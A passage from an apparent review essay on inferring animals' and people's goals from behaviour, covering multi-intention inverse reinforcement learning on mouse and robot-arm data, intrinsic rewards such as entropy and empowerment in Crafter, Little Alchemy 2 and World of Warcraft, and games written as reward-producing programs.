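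In SWIRL, remembering one previous place turns 127 states into 127², or 16,129, and each further place multiplies that number by 127 again. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), uses a small recurrent neural network instead. The network processes a recording one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps, so nobody has to decide in advance how many steps to remember.

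The analyst first chooses the number of intentions, K. The program starts with a guess at the K rewards, each of which implies a Boltzmann policy πₖ. At every step t the network gives each intention a weight fₜ,ₖ, and these weights add up to 1. The program then calculates how responsible each intention is for the action that the mouse took:

wₜ,ₖ = fₜ,ₖ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σⱼ fₜ,ⱼ πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction, and the network's weights are 0.5 for water, 0.3 for home and 0.2 for explore. Turning left has a probability of 0.8 under the water policy and 0.2 under each of the others. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each product by that sum makes water 80% responsible for the turn, home 12% and explore 8%.

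Next, the program refits each reward, counting every step in proportion to that intention's responsibility for it. The left turn counts as 0.8 of an example for water and 0.08 of an example for explore. This part needs no trial and error. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula makes the difference in Q between two actions equal to the difference in their log-probabilities. If the weighted examples for water go left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, going left has a Q that is higher by 1.4. The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the best action at the next place:

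r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The program also adjusts the network so that its weights move closer to the responsibilities. It then recalculates the responsibilities with the new rewards and the new network, and continues to alternate in this way. (Statisticians call the procedure expectation-maximisation.) In the maze, Sheng and colleagues also penalised the network for changing its weights abruptly from one step to the next. The program settled after about 140 rounds, which took five minutes on a laptop's graphics chip.

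They prove that the refitting splits exactly into separate problems, one for the network and one for each reward. This works because, given the network's weights, the program treats the intention at each step as independent of the others. The drawback is that the recurrent network uses only what has happened so far, whereas the algorithms of Zhu and colleagues and of Ke and colleagues also use later steps to label earlier ones. If a mouse sets off in an ambiguous direction and reaches the port a minute later, its arrival can help those algorithms label the start of the trip.

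### A simulated walker that gets frustrated

To test the memory, Sheng and colleagues simulated a walker on a five-by-five grid with barriers. The walker first heads for the far corner. A hidden counter goes up by one each time it meets a barrier, and the chance of switching between heading for the corner and heading back to the start is 15% times the count, up to 90%. The counter returns to zero after each switch. Predicting the switches therefore requires counting the barriers met since the last one, which a memoryless chain can't do.

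PRISM predicted held-out walks better than the memoryless method, and in the example that Sheng and colleagues show, its estimate of the walker's intention followed the hidden counter closely. Because the true rewards are known here, they could also measure the error in the state values computed from the inferred rewards. For heading back, the error was 5.60 with PRISM, 6.12 with the memoryless chain and 6.74 with a single reward. For heading to the corner, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. The single reward therefore had the lowest error for the corner, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest for both intentions. The single reward presumably captured the walker's main goal well and mostly left out the other one.

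### What a better score in the maze means

On the 238 mouse recordings, PRISM with three intentions had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, against −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 25% for a random guess among four actions. The three intentions PRISM found were water, home and explore. The policy for the water intention traces a clear path from the entrance to the water port, while the policy for the explore intention has no dominant destination and favors particular moves less strongly.

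The comparison with SWIRL is not straightforward, for two reasons. Sheng and colleagues used the version that remembers one previous place, but Ke and colleagues had already found that versions with a longer memory predict the mice better. More importantly, PRISM's network takes the mouse's place and action at each step as input, then sets the weights used to score that same action. SWIRL's score uses only earlier steps to estimate the mouse's intention.

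Suppose the player in the corridor moves at random and the program has two intentions, the button and the lever. After reading a step to the right, the network can put all its weight on the button, whose policy gives that step a probability of 0.9. After a step to the left, it can do the same with the lever. The program would then score 0.9 at every free choice, although no forecast made before the step could average better than 0.5, and its output would show the player constantly changing goals. The penalty on abrupt changes limits this in the maze but doesn't rule it out. PRISM's higher score than SWIRL's therefore can't show that it predicts the mice's next moves better.

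The score also gives little help with choosing K. In the maze it rises from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues say that the gains level off from four. They chose three because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and going home, with exploring as the third intention. This also let them compare their results with SWIRL's. Ke and colleagues tried a fourth intention and found that it mainly split explore into two similar halves. Zhu and colleagues chose two, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They regard the choice of K as an advantage, since it lets researchers decide how finely to divide behaviour according to their expertise and interests. A neuroscientist can use what they know about thirst to make that decision, but someone studying free play in Minecraft would have much less knowledge to base it on.

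The inferred rewards could be wrong even if the forecast were perfect. PRISM and hierarchical inverse Q-learning allow a separate reward for every action in every place, so for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is some set of rewards that reproduces it. The score therefore depends on the policies and the switching between them, and discarding the rewards while keeping the policies would not change it.

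Learning a reward can still help with prediction. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL predicted the held-out behaviour of mice in an open arena better than switching models that copied the mice without learning a reward. But a shaped version of the learned reward would have led to the same predictions, so this result doesn't identify the mice's reward.

Simulations are more informative on this point because the true rewards are known. When Ke and colleagues simulated an animal whose water reward depended on where it had just been, only the version of SWIRL with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the true rewards of real mice are unknown. To evaluate a new method, they therefore treated rewards inferred with SWIRL's segmentation as the ground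 truth. They also drew up ideal reward maps by hand: the water map had reward only at the port, the home map had reward only at the cage, and the exploring map had a small equal reward everywhere. Both the SWIRL-based rewards and the new method's results had a correlation of only about 0.4 with these ideal maps. The recordings can't establish whether the mice care about more than the ideal maps include or the algorithms spread reward along the route.

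Researchers add a further interpretation when they name intentions. When a mouse heads for the entrance and stays there, Zhu and colleagues call the intention "tired", while Wang and colleagues write that mice return to the cage for shelter. Both accounts predict the same path, but someone who wanted to help the mouse might leave it to sleep if it were tired, or give it somewhere to hide inside the maze if it wanted shelter.

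### Phases of movement in human-operated robot arms

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. PRISM needs a limited list of states and actions, so they sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups and the arm's movements into 32. With K set to four, and without using labels, PRISM divided the recordings into segments that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle. The boundaries were sharp and fell at similar points in recordings with different objects and surroundings. This could save a lot of work for people who cut up long recordings by hand.

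Sheng and colleagues go further and write that the rewards reveal "which objective it was pursuing at each moment", but the four categories look more like phases of movement than objectives. Someone putting a cup away and someone bringing one to a guest both approach, grasp and carry it, but they differ in where they want the cup to end up and why. One category even combines moving towards an object with moving away from it, two similar movements with opposite purposes. Unlike the latent plans that Lynch and colleagues learned from robot play, PRISM's phases each have a reward, but that doesn't make them purposes.

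Sheng and colleagues again had to use judgement to choose the number of phases. The typical probability of the recorded action rose from 8% with one intention to 31% with four and 44% with six, and showed no sign of levelling off. They stopped at four because with five or more the segments became very short and picked out brief adjustments of the gripper. They had set the penalty on abrupt changes to zero in this experiment, so the network could freely change its weights to suit each action it read.

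They also suggest that their results show discrete goal switching in both biological and artificial agents. PRISM can't test this, because it describes any recording as switches among K intentions. The robot arms were also under human control, so they are weak evidence about artificial agents' goals. Wang and colleagues describe mouse behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, several of which can be active at once, and find that this works well for movements such as sniffing while walking. People at play may well drop some projects suddenly and drift gradually into others.

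### Grouping behaviour before inferring rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing the number of intentions in advance. They object to inferring groups and rewards together, because an error in one can spread to the other and it is then hard to tell which went wrong. Their program first groups similar recordings, then infers a reward to explain each group.

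The program uses a neural network to summarise each recording as a point in an abstract space. During training, the network processes every recording twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random. The program moves the two points closer together and moves the points for other recordings away. It also moves the points for short segments towards the recording they came from. It then links each point to its nearest neighbours, looks for well-connected groups, and fits a separate reward to each group with an ordinary IRL algorithm.

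In tests, the program grouped recordings and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier method that needs the number of groups in advance. Mone and colleagues ran Ess-InfoGAIL with 3, 6 and 12 groups to test both right and wrong assumptions. Their own program doesn't need this number, and it can add a new kind of behaviour without retraining everything. It still has to determine how finely to divide behaviour, which it does by choosing settings under which the groups stay stable, but a stable group may not correspond to one goal.

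In the corridor, someone who wants to press the button and pull the lever walks exactly like someone who enjoys pacing, so the program would group them together. It might also separate two people who want the same thing but go about it differently. Mone and colleagues accept this and count different strategies as different kinds of behaviour. Their method gives each whole recording a single reward, as Babes and colleagues did in 2011, so someone would have to cut up a long session of play before using it.

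### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Most studies of this kind lack measurements from inside the animal, but *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning. Markowitz and colleagues had measured it in part of each mouse's brain while the mouse wandered around an empty arena with no food or water. They also tracked the mouse's movements with a depth camera, and software divided these movements into short recurring units such as grooming, sniffing and running.

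Wu and colleagues treated each unit as a state and the choice of the next unit as an action. From 159 sequences of behaviour, they inferred a range of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number, because dopamine varies even when a mouse does the same thing twice. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, higher than they got from methods that infer a fixed reward. Ke and colleagues had made a similar comparison on the same dataset with five switching intentions, and their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the intentions.

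The dopamine measurements were not part of the behavioural data, so a correlation with them is stronger evidence for the inferred rewards than another good prediction of behaviour. Arbitrary rewards would be unlikely to match them. Markowitz and colleagues had also shown that a simulated animal with dopamine as its reward reproduces the transitions that real mice make, which is a reason to expect the inferred rewards to resemble dopamine somewhat. But a correlation of 0.3 explains only about 9% of the variation in average dopamine between transitions. If the transitions that mice make more often also come with more dopamine, that alone could produce part of the correlation. A stricter test would check whether the inferred rewards match dopamine better than transition frequencies do.

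Wu and colleagues also report that the distribution of inferred rewards resembles the distribution of dopamine levels. This is weaker evidence, because they chose a family of lopsided distributions partly because of what neuroscientists already knew about dopamine.

A low correlation wouldn't prove the rewards wrong either. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, but shaping can alter it without changing the behaviour. Two rewards that explain the mice's behaviour equally well could therefore match dopamine to different degrees. Researchers could use dopamine to choose between them if it measured reward directly, but neuroscientists usually describe it as a teaching signal related to reward. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the one true reward.

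The comparison also concerns very small pieces of behaviour. It can help show whether a mouse finds it rewarding to sniff after running, but not whether a mouse that left the water port in Rosenberg and colleagues' maze was tired, looking for shelter or curious about the next dead end.

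## What drives players who are given no score: Crafter, Little Alchemy 2 and World of Warcraft

The programs that analysed the mice could assign a reward to almost any place in the maze, and researchers then had to interpret the result. Another approach is to list a few things a player might enjoy, write each one as a formula, and check which formula best matches the recorded play. Many of the candidates are *intrinsic rewards*, which come from the activity itself rather than from an outside score. A fixed list reduces reward ambiguity because the program can only choose from the rewards on it, but this also means the program can't find a reward that the researchers didn't think of.

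### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

Three intrinsic rewards from information theory recur in this research. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates all three for people playing Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game based on Minecraft.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different states. If p(s) is the fraction of time spent in state s, then

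H = −Σₛ p(s) log p(s)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A player who divides their time equally among four states has an entropy of 2 bits. A player who spends 97% of the time in one state and 1% in each of the other three has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

High entropy doesn't prove that a player wants variety. In the corridor with the lever and the button, each walk in the task data passes through all five cells once, which gives the highest possible entropy, 2.32 bits. But the player walked to the button only because someone had asked them to.

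*Information gain* measures how much a player learns. Lidayan and colleagues approximate it by counting how often the player has tried each action in each state, and they set the total information from N tries at log(1 + N). With natural logarithms, the first try is worth 0.69, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds only 0.10. The score for an episode, which ends when the player's character dies, is the average gain per action:

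IG = Σₛ,ₐ [log(1 + N_after) − log(1 + N_before)] / (number of actions in the episode)

Trying ten new things once each scores 0.69, compared with 0.24 for trying one new thing ten times. The formula doesn't include an action's outcome, so a first attempt that has no effect counts as much as one that produces a pickaxe.

*Empowerment* measures control over what happens next:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

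Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing probability among the actions. If four actions lead with certainty to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits. Empowerment is 0 if all four lead to the same state, or if the next state is random whatever the player does. In the corridor, the player has 1 bit of empowerment in each middle cell and 0 bits at the ends, which have only one exit. Lidayan and colleagues estimated these values from what each player had tried, then added them over all states.

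### Twenty minutes of Crafter

Crafter players look for food and water, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. Lidayan and colleagues recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum and 24 adults on the Berkeley campus. The game was too hard for the youngest children, so the analysis covers 26 children aged eight or over. After a short video about the controller, participants played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective and no visible score. None of them had seen Crafter before, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, so many probably had some idea of what people do in such games.

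The researchers measured progress mainly by a list of achievements, such as collecting a drink or making a wooden sword, which the participants couldn't see. Adults who reached more achievements tended to have higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among the children, progress was correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the children tried many actions that did nothing, which raised their information gain without helping them progress.

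The result for information gain has changed between versions of the study. An early workshop abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that human exploration correlated with all three measures. A later preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), found no significant correlation with information gain, and the 2026 version found one only in adults. The correlations with entropy and empowerment have been more stable.

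Those links may be partly built into the measures, however. Lidayan and colleagues define a state by what the player is facing, what the player carries and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe therefore puts the player in a new state, which tends to raise entropy, and lets them mine new materials, which tends to raise empowerment. Someone who only wanted a pickaxe would do well on both measures. The achievements have a similar problem because the game's designer chose them, so a player who spent 20 minutes happily watching the monsters would be counted as making little progress.

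Lidayan and colleagues write that the measures may help to motivate human exploration, but they describe their results only as correlations. They acknowledge that the scores depend on how they defined a state and that the sample was small.

Lidayan and colleagues compared the participants with programs trained by reinforcement learning for a million steps each. Adults explored further than programs rewarded for entropy or information gain. This doesn't necessarily count against these rewards as explanations of human play, because the programs had to estimate them from a much more detailed view of the game. The programs rewarded for entropy ended up with less of it, by the researchers' measure, than the other trained programs, probably because they had learned to seek variety in details that don't matter. They didn't train a program to seek empowerment, because calculating it at that scale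 would have taken too much computing power.

During the session, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may matter more early on, when many states are still new, and that empowerment may be a better guide later. But the formulas could produce this pattern even if players' motives stayed the same. Suppose a player divides their time equally among all the states discovered so far and has 1 bit of control in each. Going from 10 states to 20 adds 1 bit of entropy and 10 bits of total empowerment. Going from 100 states to 110 adds only 0.14 bits of entropy, but another 10 bits of empowerment. Anyone who discovers states at a constant rate will therefore show an early plateau in entropy and a steady rise in empowerment, whatever their goal. The trained programs showed the same pattern, although none was rewarded for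 empowerment.

Some participants talked to themselves as they played, which is more direct evidence of what they wanted. The researchers used a language model to pick out utterances that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", or asked a question. They analysed the ten children and twelve adults who said at least five things. On average, 21% of the children's utterances expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'. Children who voiced goals more often also reached more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.80), but there was no such link in the adults.

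The study had only ten children, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Lidayan and colleagues call the finding exploratory and note that voicing goals may help children explore, or that children who are keener to explore may voice more goals.

One player in the 2025 preprint stated their goal as "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Death in Crafter ends the episode, and the player loses everything they have made. Without the sound recording, a program that assumed players want achievements would have treated that death as a mistake.

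### Choosing what to combine in Little Alchemy 2

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) uses far more data, with 4,691,033 combinations tried by 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2 in three weeks. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and much later clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. On average, players made 158 attempts and ended up with 51 elements.

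Empowerment is a simpler quantity here than in Crafter. It is the number of different elements that a given element can help to make, which is 83 for the human and only 1 for the alien (a UFO). Players can't see the list of recipes, so Brändle and colleagues needed an estimate of what people would expect a combination to lead to. They trained two neural networks on some of the game's recipes, using word representations learned from Wikipedia. One network predicts whether a pair will work, and the other predicts what it will make. The empowerment of a pair is then

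E(A,B) = P(success) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × Eᵢ

where Eᵢ is the number of elements that element i is likely to lead to. Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, an 80% chance of making a human and a 20% chance of making an alien. If the networks' estimates of Eᵢ equal the true counts, the pair's empowerment is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or about 33.

The main alternative was *uncertainty-guided exploration*, which favours elements that the player has seldom used. After T attempts, an element that the player has used t times has the value

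U = √(log T / (t + 1))

so after 100 attempts, an element the player has never used has a value of 2.1 and one they have used nine times has a value of 0.7.

Brändle and colleagues paired each combination that a player tried with a random one that the player could have tried with the same elements. They used a regression to estimate how well differences in empowerment and uncertainty predicted which of the two the player had chosen. The best model used both, with coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, but accounting for this habit didn't weaken the effect of empowerment. The evidence for uncertainty is less secure, because the researchers couldn't fully distinguish its effect from random exploration in their checks.

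A pair's empowerment includes its chance of success, so players who just want their combinations to work will also appear to seek empowerment. To separate these motives, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful pairs, and failures only with other failures. The coefficient for empowerment, calculated from the game's true recipes, was 0.08. In another check, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, it was 0.12. Both are clearly above zero with this much data, but they suggest that much of the original effect came from players choosing pairs that seemed likely to work.

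The researchers also ran two smaller versions of the game online, with about 100 participants each. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels used the same recipes with scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode". Empowerment predicted choices in Tiny Alchemy, with a coefficient of 0.30, but not in Tiny Pixels. People evidently use what they know about the world to guess which elements will be useful, and they can't do this when the names and pictures are meaningless.

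### Wanting options or wanting elements

Brändle and colleagues conclude that players have an intrinsic drive for empowerment. However, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), which uses the same data, describes the players as "tasked with discovering new elements". Players of the original game were not paid or given a score, but they had less freedom to choose their goals than the participants in the Crafter study.

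This matters because a player who wants new elements has a good reason to seek empowerment. Suppose the player is rewarded only for new elements, and each is worth 1. Making the human or the alien earns 1 immediately, but the human can lead to as many as 83 further rewards and the alien to one, so a player who thinks ahead will prefer the human. Empowerment would then be part of Q, the expected return, and the reward itself would contain no preference for having options.

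The Tiny Alchemy results fit this explanation well. Participants earned ten cents for each new element, so they had a financial reason to make useful ones, and their choices followed empowerment much as the unpaid players' did. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge this similarity and say they would like to study the effect of payment further.

They also found that players were more likely to continue after making empowering elements, while recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop. This counts against the idea that players just enjoy each success as it comes. Players could still be looking ahead to elements they want to collect, since a collector also has more reason to stay when there are more left to find. Brändle and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that players may also set themselves specific goals. Someone trying to make a solar cell would combine different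 things from someone trying to make chicken soup.

Pan and colleagues gave several language models 500 attempts each at the same game. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 35 elements on average and its reasoning model o1 found 177, while people found an average of 42 in their first 500 attempts. Most people stopped long before 500, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Empowerment had almost no influence on GPT-4o's choices and more influence on o1's than on people's. These models are old now, but o1's result still shows that a high coefficient for empowerment can't establish that a player values options for their own sake. The researchers had given o1 the rules and asked it for combinations, so it could have favoured empowering elements only because they help in finding more elements.

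### Several motives at once in World of Warcraft

Researchers had tried a longer list of motives several years earlier. In the online role-playing game World of Warcraft, players fight monsters, complete quests and form groups called guilds. Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, used logs of more than 70,000 players over three years, which recorded every ten minutes where each player's character was. They took five motives from surveys of players by Nick Yee and found something in the logs to stand for each:

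| Motive | What the program measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, compared with the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to areas where players fight each other | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to areas that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the session and number of days played in a row | 0.12 |

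The method estimates the weights for the whole community. At each moment a player receives a vector of five rewards, f, and the method assumes that the player's own reward is a weighted sum, φ·f. The weights φ can't be negative, and they add up to 1, apart from rounding.

The method first learns a separate function Qⁱ for each motive. This is the return that a player would get from moving to a given area now and pursuing only that motive afterwards. It then looks for weights that make the players' actual moves seem as good as possible. If a player in state s moved to area a when they could have moved to a′, the weights should satisfy

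φ·(Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) ≥ −ξ

where Q is the list of the five Qⁱ values and ξ is an allowance for mistakes. Linear programming finds the weights that make the total allowance as small as possible.

Suppose a player has only two motives, with weights that add up to 1, and can either join a group in a dungeon or do a quest alone. The dungeon has a Q of 3 for teamwork and 1 for advancement, and the quest has 0 for teamwork and 2 for advancement. If the player chooses the dungeon, and not by mistake, teamwork must have a weight of at least 0.25. Any weight from 0.25 to 1 would explain the choice, so the program needs many choices in different situations to narrow down the weight.

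Many IRL methods need a simulator because they must work out how a player with each proposed reward would behave. Wang and colleagues instead used Q-learning, which can learn from records of what players did and what happened next, in any order. Its estimates are less reliable for moves that players seldom made. Adding up the five Q-functions is an approximation, because each is calculated as if the player will pursue only one of the five motives from the next step on. Wang and colleagues therefore used the weights to train a new, combined Q-function before making predictions.

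The combined function correctly predicted 56.5% of players' moves, compared with 45.9% when advancement was the only motive. A simple classifier that copied the players without inferring rewards predicted 31.0%. The weights also differed between groups in ways that make sense to people who know the game. For instance, players with low-level characters gave more weight to advancement, and players of priests, whose spells mostly help others, gave more to relationships.

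Wang and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.40 to mean that advancement makes up 40% of players' motivation, but this figure depends on the units. Doubling the numbers on the advancement scale and halving its weight relative to the other motives would have led to the same predictions. Some comparisons are also partly built into the measurements. For example, guild members gave more weight to relationships than other players did, but the program measured relationships by time spent in a guild.

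Wang and colleagues also followed the weights over time. The weight on advancement rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the highest possible level from 70 to 80. They describe this as an increase in motivation. But before the expansion, players at level 70 couldn't advance any further, so all moves were equally useless for advancement and their choices couldn't show how much they cared about it. The expansion may have given these players a chance to act on a motive they had all along.

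Wang and colleagues' main reservation is that the method has trouble distinguishing unusual intentions from poor play. Some people who spent hundreds of hours on quests by themselves and gained levels slowly may have enjoyed the quests, or may not have known a faster way. Yee's list contains ten motives, including discovery and role-playing, but the method used only the five that were easy to see in the logs. Because the weights must add up to 1, the method would still describe someone who mostly enjoyed looking at the scenery as a mixture of those five.

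### Situations where the candidates disagree

Even when the list of candidate motives includes the right one, ordinary play may not reveal which one it is. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated versions of entropy, information gain and empowerment for programs playing Minecraft and three Atari games. Entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, so a player who followed one would usually seem to follow the other too.

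They also measured how much the images each program saw overlapped with those human players saw. This overlap correlated at 0.89 with entropy but only 0.67 with the game's own score. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic rewards for building programs that behave like people. However, they included programs that did nothing and came last on all these measures, which would produce some correlation by itself. They also didn't know what instructions the human players had received, so some of the human recordings may have been task data.

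A better test is to put people in a situation where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with a network of 61 images. Participants moved between images by choosing among three buttons, and they had to find one of three prizes five times. A side region contained 50 images but no prizes. Two of the buttons there led to a random image in the region, and the third led back out. Someone looking for information should eventually lose interest in this region, because there is soon nothing left to learn about it. Someone who likes novelty should keep going back, because with 50 images each one remains fairly unfamiliar.

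The 57 participants in the analysis learned the layout well enough to return to the prize they had found. But many kept exploring the random region, and a model of novelty-seeking explained their choices better than models based on seeking information or surprise. This is stronger evidence than the correlations from Crafter, though the participants were looking for money rather than playing freely. Those who had found only the smallest prize explored the most, as expected if they hoped for a larger one. But some who had found the largest prize also spent time in the random region, where they had nothing more to gain.

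The prediction for empowerment depends on the version used. Under the Crafter study's formula, a player has 1 bit of control at each image in the random region and about 1.6 bits at each image on the way to the prize, so a player who prefers the states with the most control should stay out of the region. But Lidayan and colleagues added up empowerment over all the states a player had explored. A player who wants to raise that total should enter the region, because it has 50 more states to add.

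## Goals that people invent, written as programs

Suppose someone makes up a game in which they bounce a ball off the wall into a bin and lose a point for each miss. A general motive such as empowerment might help explain why people make up games, but it doesn't specify the rules of this one. To infer the player's goal, a program must be able to represent goals that nobody listed in advance.

The weighted sums of features that Abbeel and Ng used for driving can't express this game, where a throw should score 1 if the ball touches the wall and ends up in the bin, and −1 otherwise. A weighted sum would give every throw a fixed value, plus one amount for touching the wall and another for ending up in the bin. A throw that does neither must score −1, so the fixed value is −1. A throw that does only one of the two must also score −1, so both amounts are 0. A throw that does both therefore scores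 −1 instead of 1.

A designer could add a feature for "in the bin after touching the wall", but that feature already contains most of the game, and the next player's game would need a different one. The feature also requires memory, because a ball in the bin looks the same however it got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state. For those tasks, the state would have to include some history, such as which end of the corridor was visited last.

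### Scoring play with a program

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the habit of turning every goal directly into a reward function. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, instead write each goal as a short program that reads a recording of play and gives it a score. One of their participants invented a game of throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. The 2024 preprint of *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* prints the program, which looks like this in simplified form:

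```
For some ball and some wall, in this order:
  1. the player holds the ball
  2. the ball moves freely and touches the wall
  3. the player holds or touches the ball again
Score: 1 point each time this happens
```

Software turns the program into a *reward machine*, which tracks the player's progress. It enters the first stage when the player picks up a ball and the second when the player lets go. If the ball touches a wall and returns to the player, the machine gives a point.

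The game with the bin needs two changes. In step 3, the ball must come to rest in the bin. A second sequence counts every throw, wherever the ball stops. The score is twice the number of successes minus the number of throws, so three successes in five throws score 6 − 5 = 1 (three points gained and two lost).

### Ninety-eight games for a bedroom

Davidson and colleagues collected 98 games in an online experiment. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, then described a game for one player, including how to score it. They could try the game and revise it. They earned $10, plus $2 if the game met the requirements. The experiment falls somewhere between play data and task data, because participants chose their own goals but were assigned to come up with one.

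The researchers translated the descriptions by hand into a formal language based on PDDL, which computer scientists use to describe planning problems. They added to the language as they came across games it couldn't express. They left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex.

The researchers counted 126 different structures in the programs, such as "the player holds some object at some point". The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but 63 structures appeared only once. Those 63 account for about 12% of occurrences, so by a standard statistical estimate, about one in eight of the structures in further games would be new. The games also reflected common sense about objects. Many involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, and a few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

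Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It rates how closely a program g resembles the games people make:

f(g) = θ·φ(g)

Here φ(g) lists 89 features of the program and θ contains their weights. A weighted sum is enough because the program already contains the rules. Some features describe the program's structure, and two estimate whether the game is physically possible, based on what participants had done in the room. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged versions of each human game by deleting a random part and generating a random replacement. Training then adjusted the weights so the human games scored higher than the 100,352 damaged ones.

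An evolutionary search used this score to produce new games. Starting from random programs, it repeatedly altered one and kept the result if it had the highest score so far for its kind. The researchers defined 2,000 kinds, according to how many objectives a game has and whether they involve throwing, stacking and so on. The human games cover 47 of these. The search found a program for each of the 2,000, and half of those programs scored higher than the median human game.

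To check the model's ratings against people's, the researchers asked 100 new participants to rate games without telling them which were human. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the programs, including those of the human games. The preprint gives these averages, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Human games | Machine games of the same kinds | Machine games of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
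| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Human games and machine games of the same kinds did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions participants answered. This doesn't show that they are equally good, since participants often disagreed with one another, and even the human games averaged less than 3 for being human-like. Ratings dropped more clearly for machine games of new kinds. One of these games awards points for stacks of blocks and takes away four points for each golf ball that lands in a bin, so the best strategy is to leave the golf balls alone. Each rule makes sense on its own, but it's hard to imagine anyone combining them.

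An IRL program could use a model of the games people tend to invent to choose which goals to consider first. Davidson and colleagues suggest this use but leave it to future work. The ratings suggest such a model would be most reliable for players whose games resemble the original 98.

### Inferring a game from a few shots

A second study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler world to infer goals from behaviour. Players launch a ball into a scene with bins, boxes, conveyor belts and portals, as in the video game Angry Birds, and choose only the power and angle of each shot. The researchers recruited 107 people to invent games for five scenes, assign points to the outcomes and record at least six shots at each game. They had 394 games after excluding 20 people who made no real attempt to follow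 the instructions. A language model drafted the programs for these games, and the researchers checked them.

A condition in these programs can require that something happens at some point while the ball is in flight, that something is true once everything has come to rest, or that events happen in a certain order. One participant gave 5 points for lifting the ball over the conveyor belts without hitting the portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin and −5 for hitting the portal. A shot that hits the portal and still lands in the top bin scores 5 points (10 − 5).

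A shot can have any of 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so the researchers could simulate all 36,000 possible shots for every game. They measured how much precision a game requires by comparing its best shot with the average over the 25 shots within 2% of its power and 2 degrees of its angle. If the best shot scores 10 and the other 24 score nothing, the average is 0.4, a drop of 96%. Players had lower average scores in games with larger drops (a correlation of −0.52). They also rated these games as somewhat harder after playing (0.22), but not before, so they apparently had to play their own games to find out how precise they needed to be.

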